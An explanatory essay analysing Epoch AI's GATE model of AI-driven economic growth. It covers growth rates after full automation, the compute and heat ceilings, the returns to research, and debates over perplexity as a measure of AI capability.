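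Even a reliable historical figure might be a poor guide to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti fit their model to decades in which AI hardly mattered, and that they assume new ideas help with all tasks alike. In practice, inventors would aim at the tasks that hold up everything else, because those would offer the largest rewards. GATE doesn't allow for this either, since it automates tasks in a fixed order. Coey also suggests that AI could make people more productive at bottleneck tasks without replacing them, which neither model allows for. GATE does already have the digital workers that Coey proposes adding, whose number can grow through investment.

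Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes further and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once none of the weak links is human labour. This is true in GATE at full automation, because the planner can then expand the labour on every task. The dispute is then about when machines will be able to do the last human tasks, many of which are physical. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and caring for a confused patient at night. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match typical workers around 2030 and world growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. The post supports this mainly with AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks and a few results in robot dexterity, which is thin evidence for such an early date.

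Bayesian Investor expects energy to remain a bottleneck even then. Phil Trammell argues that research could be another, in a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. Millions of virtual researchers might still make limited progress if they could not divide up a problem, coordinate their work and combine the results. The parameter ρ covers neither limit, because it applies only to the mix of labour tasks.

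## Output growth after full automation

At full automation, GATE's labour bottleneck starts to disappear, and the economy moves towards the steady exponential growth of the AK model. Its growth rate then depends mainly on the price of digital labour and on how much output the planner reinvests. Epoch AI has doubts about the model's predictions for this period, but the published formulas and default settings are enough to calculate them.

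### The cost of a unit of effective labour

GATE numbers the tasks from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. Once AI has had enough training, a digital worker on task i needs this much running compute:

R_i = 10^(15+9i) eFLOP a year

The compute needed to run a digital worker rises about eightfold with each tenth of the scale. A digital worker whose time was spread evenly over all tasks would need the average of these amounts, about 4.8 × 10^22 eFLOP a year, and would supply one unit of effective labour.

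The planner can get the same unit for less by using many digital workers on cheap tasks and few on expensive ones. The least it can pay is

P = (∫ R_i^(1−σ) di)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61 by default. This comes to about 5 × 10^21 eFLOP a year, a tenth of the cost of the even spread. The cheapest mix puts about 285,000 times as many digital workers on the easiest task as on the hardest, yet the hardest tenth of tasks still uses 56% of the compute. At this price, all the compute that Epoch thinks was available for running AI in early 2025 would have supplied about two million units of effective labour, compared with a human workforce of 3.6 billion.

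That figure assumes enough training for every task to run on its minimum compute, which takes a training run of 10^36.5 eFLOP. Full automation comes earlier, at 10^34 eFLOP, when more than a third of tasks still need more than their minimum. At that point, a unit of effective labour from digital workers alone takes about 5 × 10^25 eFLOP a year, 10,000 times the minimum. People would therefore keep doing the hardest tasks for some time after AI became able to do them.

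Even without surcharges, a person doing the hardest task saves the compute needed for 200 units of effective labour. The *GATE* paper therefore describes a "gradual convergence" to AK growth, which is complete only when digital workers greatly outweigh people.

### Two inputs that money can buy

Suppose that digital workers supply nearly all labour and that all chips are running them. Let X be the dollar value of the chips, H the number of operations a year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform, and S the software factor that turns operations into effective compute. The chips then supply H × S × X / P units of effective labour, and the production function becomes

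Y = A × (H × S × X / P)^0.65 × K^0.35

The exponents still add up to one, but investment can now increase both X and K. If the planner doubles the stocks of chips and machines, output doubles, however large those stocks already are.

With W for the combined value of chips and ordinary capital, held in the best proportions, the formula shrinks to

Y = B × W

B is constant if TFP, chips and software stop improving. Textbooks write this equation as Y = AK and call it the AK model. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of the economic theory, Trammell and Korinek interpret the constant as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As long as that number stays the same and is high enough to outpace wear, the stock of machines grows exponentially even if the population doesn't grow.

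### From return to growth

The planner's preferences determine how much growth a given return on investment produces. For the objective that GATE uses, the best plan satisfies

g = (r − β) / η

where g is the growth rate of consumption per head and r is the return on investment after depreciation. β and η are the planner's discount rate and risk aversion, 5% and 1.45 by default, so each additional percentage point of growth requires 1.45 points more return. Growth of 30% therefore needs a net return of 0.05 + 1.45 × 0.30, or about 48%. (These are continuously compounded rates. A continuous 30% amounts to 35% from one year to the next.)

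Ordinary capital earns far less than that. In GATE's 2025 economy, an extra dollar of buildings and machines adds 8.6 cents of output a year, but 6.5 cents of that is lost to depreciation.

The first digital workers would earn a much higher return, roughly 3.1 times their cost every year. At the 2025 price of 10^18 eFLOP a year per dollar, and without surcharges, one unit of effective labour needs about $4,800 worth of chips. With the machines and workforce of 2025, another unit would add about $15,200 a year to world output.

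That return could not last, because a flood of digital workers would soon be short of machines and buildings. As the planner bought chips, the return on chips would fall and the return on machines would rise. In a Cobb–Douglas economy with constant returns, the two movements offset each other in a precise way: the return on chips to the power 0.65, multiplied by the return on machines to the power 0.35, always gives the same number. When the two returns meet, they must therefore meet at

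3.14^0.65 × 0.086^0.35 ≈ 0.89

A dollar of new investment would then add 89 cents of output a year before depreciation. Chips depreciate by 30% a year and machines by 6.5%. Once the planner has equalized the returns on the two after depreciation, the net return is about 68%, and the consumption rule gives growth of 43% a year. This calculation leaves out adjustment costs, which limit how fast the planner can expand either stock.

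Cheaper compute raises the return further. Because effective labour has an exponent of 0.65, a tenfold fall in the price of effective compute multiplies the return before depreciation by 10^0.65, or about 4.5. With the default preferences and no adjustment costs, the formulas give these results:

| Price of effective compute | Chips for one unit of effective labour | Yearly output from an extra dollar | Net return | Time for output to double |
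|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the 2025 price | $48,000 | $0.20 | 2% | No growth |
| 2025 price | $4,800 | $0.89 | 68% | 1.6 years |
| A tenth of the 2025 price | $480 | $4.00 | 376% | 3 months |
| A hundredth of the 2025 price | $48 | $17.80 | 1,750% | 3 weeks |

The bottom two rows show what the equations give without frictions and are not forecasts. In both, output grows more than tenfold in a year, and Potlogea and Ho describe growth above 1,000% a year as absurdly high.

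Compute would probably be far cheaper by the time of full automation than in 2025. At 2025 prices, the chips needed to complete a training run of 10^34 eFLOP in one year would cost $10 quadrillion, or 90 times world output. But the surcharges at the threshold would raise the cost of effective labour. Unless further training had already removed them, effective compute would have to be 10,000 times cheaper than in 2025 just to bring a unit of effective labour down to $4,800.

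### How much the result depends on saving and robots

A high return produces fast growth only if somebody reinvests the proceeds. For output to grow at 43% a year, GATE's planner has to invest about 72% of it. The world saves about 27%, according to the figure Epoch uses to estimate the capital stock. At that saving rate and 2025 compute prices, growth could not exceed about 5% a year, because three quarters of the investment would replace worn-out chips and machines. If compute cost a tenth as much, saving 27% would be enough for growth of 86% a year.

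The parameter η, which Epoch lets users set from 1 to 6, has a similarly large effect. With a net return of 68%, growth is 63% a year when η is 1 but only about 10% when η is 6, because the planner then places little value on making already rich descendants richer. The discount rate matters much less. Raising it from 3% to 7% lowers growth by less than three percentage points.

The cost of robots could affect growth more than either preference. With the default preferences, growth stays above 30% only while a unit of effective labour requires less than about $7,100 of equipment that wears out as quickly as chips do. GATE counts only the chips. If robot bodies pushed the average cost well above that level, growth would fall below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, and cheaper compute would do little to lower the cost of motors and joints. Better robot manufacturing would help, but GATE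 has no equation for it.

Epoch has published no written figures for growth after full automation to compare with these calculations. The *GATE* paper plots consumption growth in sample runs but gives no rates in its text. According to the *GATE* launch post, growth during automation reaches 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%, or roughly 6% to 60% a year. Potlogea and Ho report explosive growth around the point of full automation but do not follow it further. The 43% estimate falls within the launch post's range, but this is a weak check because the estimate ignores adjustment costs and holds compute at its 2025 price.

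### Why accumulation alone leads to a plateau

Once B stops changing, the return on investment also stays constant, so output still grows exponentially but at a fixed rate. More chips allow more digital workers, who help to build more chips, but a dollar of investment adds no more output than it did the year before. The *GATE* paper calls this plateau in the growth rate "a frequent prediction" of models that rely only on the accumulation of inputs, and includes testing how well it holds up among its suggestions for future work.

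GATE's plateau would begin some time after full automation, because the planner can keep paying for research that improves chips and software, which raises B. Epoch's default limits allow hardware to become 100,000 times better than in 2025 and software 10,000 times better, which together would make effective compute a billion times cheaper. Without frictions, an extra dollar of investment would then add more than $600,000 of output a year. No economy could expand fast enough to exploit such a return, so adjustment costs determine the height of the plateau in the simulation. GATE's ceiling on the heat from computing would eventually end the plateau.

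### What happens when TFP rises too

The plateau also depends on constant TFP. If TFP instead rose by 1% a year for reasons outside the model, this would add about 1.5 percentage points to long-run growth in an economy of human workers, since some of the extra output would be invested in more machines. In an AK economy, it would raise the return on investment every year, so the growth rate would keep rising. With the 2025 price of compute and no frictions, growth would climb from 43% to about 105% over 70 years.

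A stronger effect appears if AI also does the research that raises TFP. Higher output then pays for more research, which raises output again. Trammell and Korinek give the condition under which this loop runs away. In their simplified version, with symbols changed to avoid a clash with the discount rate, the economy follows two equations:

Y ∝ A × K^α

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × K^λ

K now stands for everything that investment can increase, and α is its exponent in production. The parameter φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how strongly research responds to more resources. If capital keeps pace with output, K rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the second equation shows that TFP growth speeds up as technology improves if

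λ / (1 − α) > φ

At an ordinary α of 0.35, the loop starts only if λ/φ is above 0.65. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the ratio is about one third for the whole economy, so automating research while people still did the production would not start the loop. At full automation, α equals 1 and the threshold falls to zero, so any positive λ is enough.

The result is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If output doubled in eight years, then in four, then in two and so on, it would become infinite after sixteen years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts an early example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and the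 date has now passed. A hyperbola can fit the past closely and still fail once growth meets a limit, so the date at which output becomes infinite is best understood as the latest the model could break down.

Infinite output is also a practical problem for GATE, and one reason it holds TFP constant. The program needs to search 160 years ahead, but the equations have no solution after output becomes infinite. The planner's lifetime benefit would still be finite at the default η, because the benefit from any one year's consumption has an upper limit. According to the *GATE* paper, a version with rising TFP would probably need explicit limits on energy, heat and raw materials.

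GATE already contains one feedback loop, in which output funds research on chips and software, and that research raises output. If chips and software could improve without limit, growth after full automation would be hyperbolic even with constant TFP. The plateau therefore depends on assuming both that technology outside computing does not improve at all and that progress in computing eventually ends. Most economists would reject the first assumption, so in this respect the plateau is more likely to be too low than too high.

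### Growth models that include research

Other recent models show how much difference the omission can make. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors is automated. They also find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. In GATE's default run, growth passes 30% only after far more automation than that, so leaving out general research matters before full automation as well as after it.

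The six-year figure depends heavily on extra research effort continuing to improve software. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that λ/φ has been above 1 for software and about 5 for semiconductors, both far higher than for the economy as a whole. They caution that these estimates leave out spillovers from other industries and the contribution of other inputs. If software improved partly because researchers had more computing power for experiments each year, research effort alone would improve it less than the estimates suggest.

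*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a result closer to GATE's. In its model, full automation makes long-run growth proportional to the growth of compute and robots, while under partial automation growth still depends on making scarce human labour more productive. The paper concludes that a tenfold acceleration is possible only with full automation. Both models make full automation a condition for permanently explosive growth. GATE also produces explosive growth at 50 to 70% automation, but that growth would not last if automation stopped there.

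Growiec and Prettner agree with Trammell and Korinek that automating production would transform growth, but they differ on the effect of automating research alone. Growiec and Prettner cite earlier work by Growiec in which fully automating either production or research is enough for a singularity. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with λ/φ at one third, automating research alone would raise long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. At GATE's default population growth, that is an increase from 0.08% to 0.13% a year. They do expect a temporary burst of faster progress as computing power moves into research.

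Some models track software instead of the economy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) assumes that AI research is fully automated and calculates that the growth rate of software quality would increase more than tenfold in about a year and a half. By then, software quality would have doubled nine times, a 512-fold improvement. In GATE, software progress slows toward the 10,000-fold limit, and at a 512-fold improvement it is already only a third as fast as it would be without the limit. A tenfold rise in the growth of software quality also would not raise output growth tenfold, because people, machines and chips do not multiply at the same pace.

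Several forces could keep TFP growth bounded even with automated research. Trammell and Korinek discuss the possibility that research consists largely of experiments that must be done in sequence, so that additional researchers eventually add nothing. Companies might also invest less in innovation if rivals could make each invention obsolete within months. Progress might also depend on information from real economic activity, such as how a product performs in use, which no number of virtual researchers could produce by thinking. If such limits held TFP growth to a steady rate, output growth would not be hyperbolic, but in a fully automated economy it would still keep accelerating, because steady TFP growth keeps raising the return on investment.

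### Land and other fixed factors

Growth could also fall below the plateau if production needs something that investment cannot increase. In GATE, users can bring in such an input, land or natural resources, by raising its exponent, μ, from the default of 0 to as much as 0.3. The full formula is

Y = A × E^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

where F is the fixed factor. When μ is above 0, the exponents on effective labour and capital no longer add up to one. Doubling chips and machines then less than doubles output, and diminishing returns come back.

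How quickly diminishing returns take effect depends on μ. The return before depreciation falls in proportion to W^(−μ), where W is the value of chips and machines. At a μ of 0.05, each tenfold increase in W lowers the return by 11%. If growth started at about 43%, it would be 37% after the first tenfold increase and 31% after the second. At a μ of 0.3, the first tenfold increase would halve the return and bring growth down to about 15%. Growth would eventually stop in either case if TFP, chips and software were no longer improving.

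An economy with limited land can keep growing if TFP keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek show that its long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of TFP divided by the share of income that goes to fixed factors such as land. If that share is 5%, TFP growth of 1% a year supports output growth of 20% a year. Before full automation, when labour is also effectively fixed, the same TFP growth would support output growth of only about 1.5% a year.

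If AI also automates research, growth can be hyperbolic even with a fixed factor such as land, which matters less in this type of model than the productivity of research. The exponent on everything that investment can increase is now 1 − μ, so the condition for hyperbolic growth becomes λ/φ > μ. The estimate of λ/φ for the whole economy is one third, which is well above a μ of 0.05 and slightly above 0.3, the highest value Epoch allows.

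These formulas assume that machines can partly make up for a shortage of land, always to the same degree. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines are poor substitutes for a fixed factor such as land, that factor's share of income will rise towards 100% and growth will eventually stop. They think this limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, with no appreciable upward trend, and humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. That margin is wide for an economy growing at 3% a year, but it would be gone in about 20 years if energy use rose in step with output at 43% a year.

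## Compute and capability after full automation

GATE puts a heat ceiling on the energy used for computing, but sets no limit on the energy the economy as a whole can use. This ceiling, together with limits on how good chips and algorithms can become, caps the amount of AI the world can ever run. At the default settings, effective compute stops rising about 14 orders of magnitude above its 2025 level. AI capability stops rising much earlier, because the model measures it only against the tasks that people do.

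### How chips and algorithms improve

Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of operations a year that a dollar's worth of new chips can perform. In the *GATE* paper, it follows this law:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ × D

D = (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

I is yearly spending on hardware research, H_0 is the efficiency of chips at the start of 2025, and H_max is its limit. As in the growth models above, φ stands for the rising difficulty of finding improvements and λ for the response to spending. Epoch chooses the constant θ so that H initially grows by 27.5% a year. Software efficiency, S, follows the same law with its own constants and initially grows by 70% a year.

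D is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls by the same amount with every order of magnitude of progress, until it reaches 0 at the limit. The default limit for software is a 10,000-fold improvement over 2025. Progress is therefore half as fast as it would be without the limit once software is 100 times better than in 2025, and a quarter as fast once it is 1,000 times better.

Suppose research spending grows just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Software then takes about 11 years to become 100 times better and another 10 years to improve another tenfold. Hardware has five orders of magnitude to cover and starts more slowly, so it takes about 32 years to get halfway, a 316-fold improvement. The planner can spend more than this, but with λ at its default of 0.14, a tenfold increase in spending makes progress only 38% faster.

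Two more equations turn efficiency into a quantity of computing:

yearly change in Q = I_q × H − 0.3 × Q

usable compute = Q / (1 + Q / C_L)

Q is the number of operations that all existing chips could perform in a year, and I_q is spending on chips after adjustment costs. The 0.3 is the fraction of capacity lost each year. C_L is the heat ceiling, 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year by default. Effective compute is usable compute multiplied by S.

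### The heat ceiling

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and the planet can shed only so much heat without warming up. Epoch AI limits computing to 1% of the energy that the Earth gives off in a year, or about 5 × 10^22 joules, which is roughly 100 times humanity's total energy use today. Epoch multiplies this limit by 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, an estimate of the highest efficiency the current type of chip could ever reach, and rounds the result down.

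Under the radiation law that Epoch uses, the Earth's surface would be about 0.75°C warmer if the planet gave off 1% more heat. Epoch gets the top of its plausible range for the ceiling, 5 × 10^41 FLOP a year, by assuming that computing uses as much energy as the whole Earth gives off. That would warm the surface by more than 50°C, so nobody could build that many computers on an inhabited planet.

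The default is also generous because it assumes ideal chips from the start. An H100 draws about 700 watts and performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. With H100s, the same energy budget would allow only 7 × 10^34 FLOP a year, almost 3,000 times less than the ceiling.

Part of that gap comes from a mismatch in precision. Epoch's figure for the H100 is its speed with 16-bit numbers, while the limit of 5 × 10^15 operations per joule is for 4-bit numbers, which are less precise. Epoch puts the 16-bit limit at about 3 × 10^14. Using the 16-bit limit would lower both the heat ceiling and the maximum hardware efficiency by a factor of about 16. AI developers may well be able to use less precise arithmetic, but that would be a change in how they use chips, and GATE already has a separate term for software progress.

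### Fourteen orders of magnitude

Epoch estimates that about 10^28 FLOP a year was available for running AI at the start of 2025. The heat ceiling is 10.3 orders of magnitude above that, and better software can add another four, for a total of 14.3. Effective compute therefore cannot exceed 2 × 10^42 eFLOP a year.

The five orders of magnitude of possible progress in hardware make the ceiling cheaper to reach but do not raise this total. With the best chips the model allows, a stock with a nominal capacity equal to the ceiling would cost $2 quadrillion, about 18 times the world's yearly output in 2025. With 2025 chips, it would cost 100,000 times as much.

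The software limit is the most speculative of these numbers. Epoch reached it by comparing three rough arguments. First, it estimated the smallest amount of computing that could train a good image classifier and found that current methods use about ten orders of magnitude more. Second, it compared the training run needed for human-level AI with the computation in the first 30 years of a person's life and found a gap of about 12 orders of magnitude. Third, it noted that algorithms have improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and supposed that they could do so again. Epoch's default follows the third argument, which gives the lowest figure.

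If software could improve by 12 orders of magnitude, the top of the range in Epoch AI's documentation, effective compute could rise by 22 orders of magnitude instead of 14. With the lowest plausible values for both heat and software, effective compute could rise by about nine orders of magnitude, and with the highest, by about 26.

### When growth ends

After full automation, output rises in step with effective compute as long as ordinary capital keeps pace. The ceiling therefore limits how long any given growth rate can last:

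| Starting point | Orders of magnitude left | Years at 30% growth | Years at 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025, 10^28 eFLOP a year | 14.3 | 126 | 48 |
| Full automation, about 10^34 eFLOP a year | 8.3 | 73 | 28 |

The second row assumes that the world's effective compute at full automation about equals the 10^34 eFLOP training run that full automation requires. If the planner is also running a lot of AI by then, effective compute can grow less before it reaches its limit. The results are not very sensitive to errors in the limits. Raising a limit by an order of magnitude adds nine years at 30% growth and just over three at 100%.

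The ceiling takes effect gradually. When the nominal capacity of all chips equals C_L, only half of it is usable, and a new chip adds a quarter of its nominal capacity. When usable compute reaches 90% of the ceiling, a new chip adds 1% of its nominal capacity, so the planner has little reason to buy chips except to replace old ones.

With software at its limit as well, effective labour stops growing at about 4 × 10^20 units, more than 100 billion for every human worker in 2025. The planner can still add machines and buildings, but each one contributes less than the last, as in an economy without AI. The steady growth of the AK model ends, and output levels off. Population growth adds almost nothing to output, because people do a negligible share of the work. If the population kept growing by 0.25% a year, output per person would slowly fall.

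Output would by then be roughly 100 billion times its 2025 level, which is a good reason not to take the end date literally. GATE applies the heat limit only to chips, so factories, vehicles and buildings in the model can multiply without warming the planet. Even if the rest of the economy used only a millionth as much energy per dollar as today's economy, it would need about ten times as much energy as the Earth gives off. Other physical limits would therefore stop growth well before computing reached its ceiling. The table shows the longest that growth could last within the model.

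### Two sets of returns to research

How quickly the economy approaches these limits depends on the ratio λ/φ, which Epoch calls the returns to research. Epoch has published two conflicting sets of values. Its online documentation puts the ratio at 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware. The parameter tables in the *GATE* paper list λ and φ separately, and those values make λ/φ about 0.44 for software and 1.8 for hardware.

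The difference comes from how Epoch derived the parameters. It began with a λ of 0.4, based on a study of the chess program Stockfish, and divided it by 1.25 and by 5.2 to get two values of φ. It then multiplied λ by 0.35, because some extra spending raises researchers' pay instead of funding more research. This reduced λ to 0.14, but Epoch left φ unchanged, so both ratios of λ to φ fell to 35% of their original values. The paper's software table also appears to swap two numbers, giving 0.0625 as the default λ and 0.14 as the bottom of its range.

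The two sets of values have very different implications for the cost of progress. These figures follow from the law without its damping term:

| Returns to research | Yearly rise in spending needed to keep the 2025 pace | Yearly spending at the start of 2025 | Yearly spending once efficiency is 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 1.25 | 53% | $5 billion | $200 billion |
| Software, 0.44 | 236% | $5 billion | $186 trillion |
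| Hardware, 5.2 | 5% | $100 billion | $240 billion |
| Hardware, 1.8 | 14% | $100 billion | $1.25 trillion |

With the lower value for software, keeping up the pace would eventually cost more than the world's entire output in 2025. A fully automated economy might be able to afford that, but earlier economies could not.

A ratio of 1 is the dividing line if research spending rises in proportion to efficiency. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−φ). If λ is larger than φ, each improvement speeds up the next, and without a limit, efficiency would become infinite in finite time. If λ is smaller, progress slows. This condition is central to the idea of a software-only takeoff, in which better AI also increases the supply of AI researchers.

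Whether returns are above or below 1 matters less in GATE, because research spending comes out of world output and can grow faster than efficiency. Epoch AI's documentation associates returns below 1 with slowing progress even when investment increases, but progress slows only if investment grows too slowly. If spending grows exponentially at a steady rate, efficiency eventually does too, at λ/φ times that rate. Even with returns of 0.44, software would keep improving until it came close to its limit. The discrepancy therefore affects the speed and cost of progress, but not the limit that software approaches.

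It isn't clear which set is right, and the answer may differ for hardware and software. According to the documentation, the hardware estimate of 5.2 compares progress with research spending in dollars, so it already includes any rise in researchers' pay. This favours the higher figure for hardware. The software estimate seems to measure research by the amount of work done, so converting it to dollars would require the 0.35 factor. This favours the lower figure of 0.44 for software.

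The documentation treats the ratio itself as a setting, which suggests that the playground uses 1.25 and 5.2. But the paper's value for the hardware constant θ, 0.192, can be reproduced only with the mismatched pair of λ and φ. Epoch would have to publish the code to settle this.

### The end of training

In GATE, training has value because it increases the share of tasks that AI can do. Epoch AI explains that once that share reaches 100%, the compute used for training falls to zero. All effective compute then goes into running digital workers.

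The published equations suggest that this happens somewhat later. At the threshold for full automation, the hardest tasks still carry a surcharge on their running compute, which further training reduces:

| Training run, eFLOP | Running compute for one unit of effective labour, eFLOP a year |
|---|---|
| 10^34, the threshold for full automation | 5 × 10^25 |
| 10^35 | 5 × 10^23 |
| 10^36 | 10^22 |
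| 10^36.5 | 5 × 10^21 |

A training run ten times larger would thus let the same chips supply about 100 times as much labour, which gives the planner a strong reason to continue. If effective compute doubled every year, the extra 2.5 orders of magnitude would take about eight years.

Beyond 10^36.5 eFLOP, additional training has no effect. Every task already runs on its minimum compute, so a system trained with ten times this threshold is no more capable and takes no less compute to run.

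Digital workers keep getting cheaper as chips and software improve. If both reached their limits, a digital worker on the hardest task would need a tenth of a cent's worth of chips, down from a million dollars' worth in 2025. The economy can therefore employ vastly more digital workers, but each one still does only what a person could do.

### No quantity for superintelligence

GATE has no variable for superintelligence, which usually means AI far more able than the best human experts. Its unit of AI labour can't represent superintelligence, because Epoch defines digital workers by the number of people needed to do the same work. A faster or better system can count as many people, but the definition can't be applied to work that no number of people could do, such as producing a proof that no human mathematician would ever find.

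In its documentation, Epoch AI warns that GATE is "likely to make poor predictions" for the years around full automation and beyond. For example, training ends in the model, but in reality more training might still be worthwhile because AI might do valuable work that is beyond human ability. Epoch therefore largely accepts Greenblatt's objection that GATE ignores superhuman performance.

The omission could be large. If the planner devoted a full year of effective compute at the ceiling to training, the run would be 5.8 orders of magnitude larger than the run that meets the training requirement of every human task. GATE's FLOP gap, the increase in training that automates the economy, is 5.9 orders of magnitude, so there is room for another increase of about the same size. The model assumes that this further increase would achieve nothing.

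In GATE, the curve for effective compute can be read roughly as a curve for capability only until full automation. Up to that point, more training compute means AI can do more tasks. Research on scaling laws also shows that AI performance improves predictably with compute. But extending the automation formula to the ceiling would have AI doing 188% of human tasks, which is meaningless.

After full automation, nearly all compute in GATE runs AI systems that already exist, so a thousandfold increase in effective compute means a thousand times as many digital workers at the same level of skill. Such a large workforce might make discoveries that no human team could, but GATE doesn't model these, because it holds TFP constant. The closest thing GATE has to a measure of ability is the size of the largest training run, which stops growing.

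Effective compute is an imperfect measure of ability even before full automation. The *GATE* paper points out that some algorithmic advances reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, while others make new abilities possible without saving much compute. Effective compute does not distinguish between them. Epoch could not model them separately because the relationship between the two kinds of progress is poorly understood.

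Epoch AI's capabilities index combines the results of many tests into one score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rises almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, although the training compute of leading models had been growing at a fairly steady rate since 2020. The speedup came at about the time when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Epoch AI uses the index to estimate how much of the gain came from more compute and how much from better software. Researchers can use these estimates to express past gains in effective compute, but they can't tell from them how much ability the next order of magnitude of effective compute will bring.

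### Perplexity as a measure beyond the human level

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that come next. It is calculated from the model's loss, which can keep falling until only the text's inherent unpredictability remains, so the measure can keep improving beyond human ability.

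Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss figures, going back to GPT-3.5, and hoped that the measure would inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Under their proposal, developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in intelligence.

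Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One drawback is that developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so the measurement doesn't reflect anything the model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning.

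The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists some of Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which should make it the better model, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. Kaplan also warned that developers could change the measured loss by adjusting how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

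Loss misses some of a model's capability, and an estimate for models that anyone can download suggests how much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as the scores of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, particularly if a cap left developers with no other way to improve their models.

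Another objection is mathematical. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a model that is right more often can still score worse if it is overconfident when wrong.

Even so, perplexity may be a better guide than the amount of compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate to be one of several measures. One commentator quoted there prefers it to compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity reflects these efficiency gains directly, at least in pretraining, whereas effective compute depends on a separate estimate of them.

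Adding perplexity to GATE would require two more formulas. The first would convert loss into the ability to do particular kinds of work, though Kaplan's examples show that models with the same loss can differ widely in ability. The second would put an economic value on work that no number of people could do, which GATE can't currently price because it values AI labour by the human labour it replaces.

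## Why growth explodes without an instant jump

In GATE, world output cannot multiply tenfold overnight, even once AI can do every task. Digital workers need machines and buildings to work with, and they need chips, which are costly to add quickly. AI also gains abilities gradually as training grows, and the planner won't give up all of today's consumption for faster growth. Removing these four constraints one at a time shows how much each matters.

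### Explosion, jump and singularity

Explosive growth is a high growth rate, above 30% a year. A jump is a sudden rise in the level of output, whatever growth rate follows it. A singularity, in the strict economic sense, means that output becomes infinite on a finite date. These invented examples all start from an output of 100:

| Year | Explosive growth, 40% a year | Threefold jump in year 3, otherwise 3% growth | Singularity in year 5 |
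|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 140 | 103 | 125 |
| 2 | 196 | 106 | 167 |
| 3 | 274 | 328 | 250 |
| 4 | 384 | 338 | 500 |
| 5 | 538 | 348 | Infinite |

In year 3 the three economies are similar in size, but over the next year they grow by 40%, 3% and 100%. Yearly figures can make a jump look like an explosion. The jump appears as 209% growth in one year, which could equally mean that output tripled overnight or rose steadily for twelve months.

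GATE's simulations resemble the first column, except that growth speeds up as automation advances. The *GATE* launch post describes gains that arrive over roughly a decade.

Some other models do reach a singularity. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulate one in an economy where AI automates research as well as production. Their simulation leaves out fixed factors, which they think will probably hold back both output and new ideas eventually. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy that reaches infinite output by accumulating data to automate tasks. The stock of data grows at a higher percentage rate as it gets larger. GATE has neither mechanism, because it holds TFP constant and has no variable for data.

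### A hundredfold more labour overnight

The production function itself would allow a jump. If effective labour rose a hundredfold overnight while machines and buildings stayed the same, output would rise by a factor of 100^0.65, or about 20, because output varies with the 0.65 power of effective labour. An economy producing $110 trillion a year would then be producing at a rate of about $2,200 trillion a year.

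The new workers would be very short of equipment, so an extra dollar of ordinary capital would add $1.71 of output a year, compared with 8.6 cents before. If the world invested half its output in ordinary capital, output would grow by a further 35% in the first year, 25% in the second and 18% in the third. By the time capital had returned to its old ratio of about four times yearly output, output would be a hundred times its original level. With no further rise in effective labour, growth would then fade away, so the experiment produces a jump and a burst of explosive growth but no singularity.

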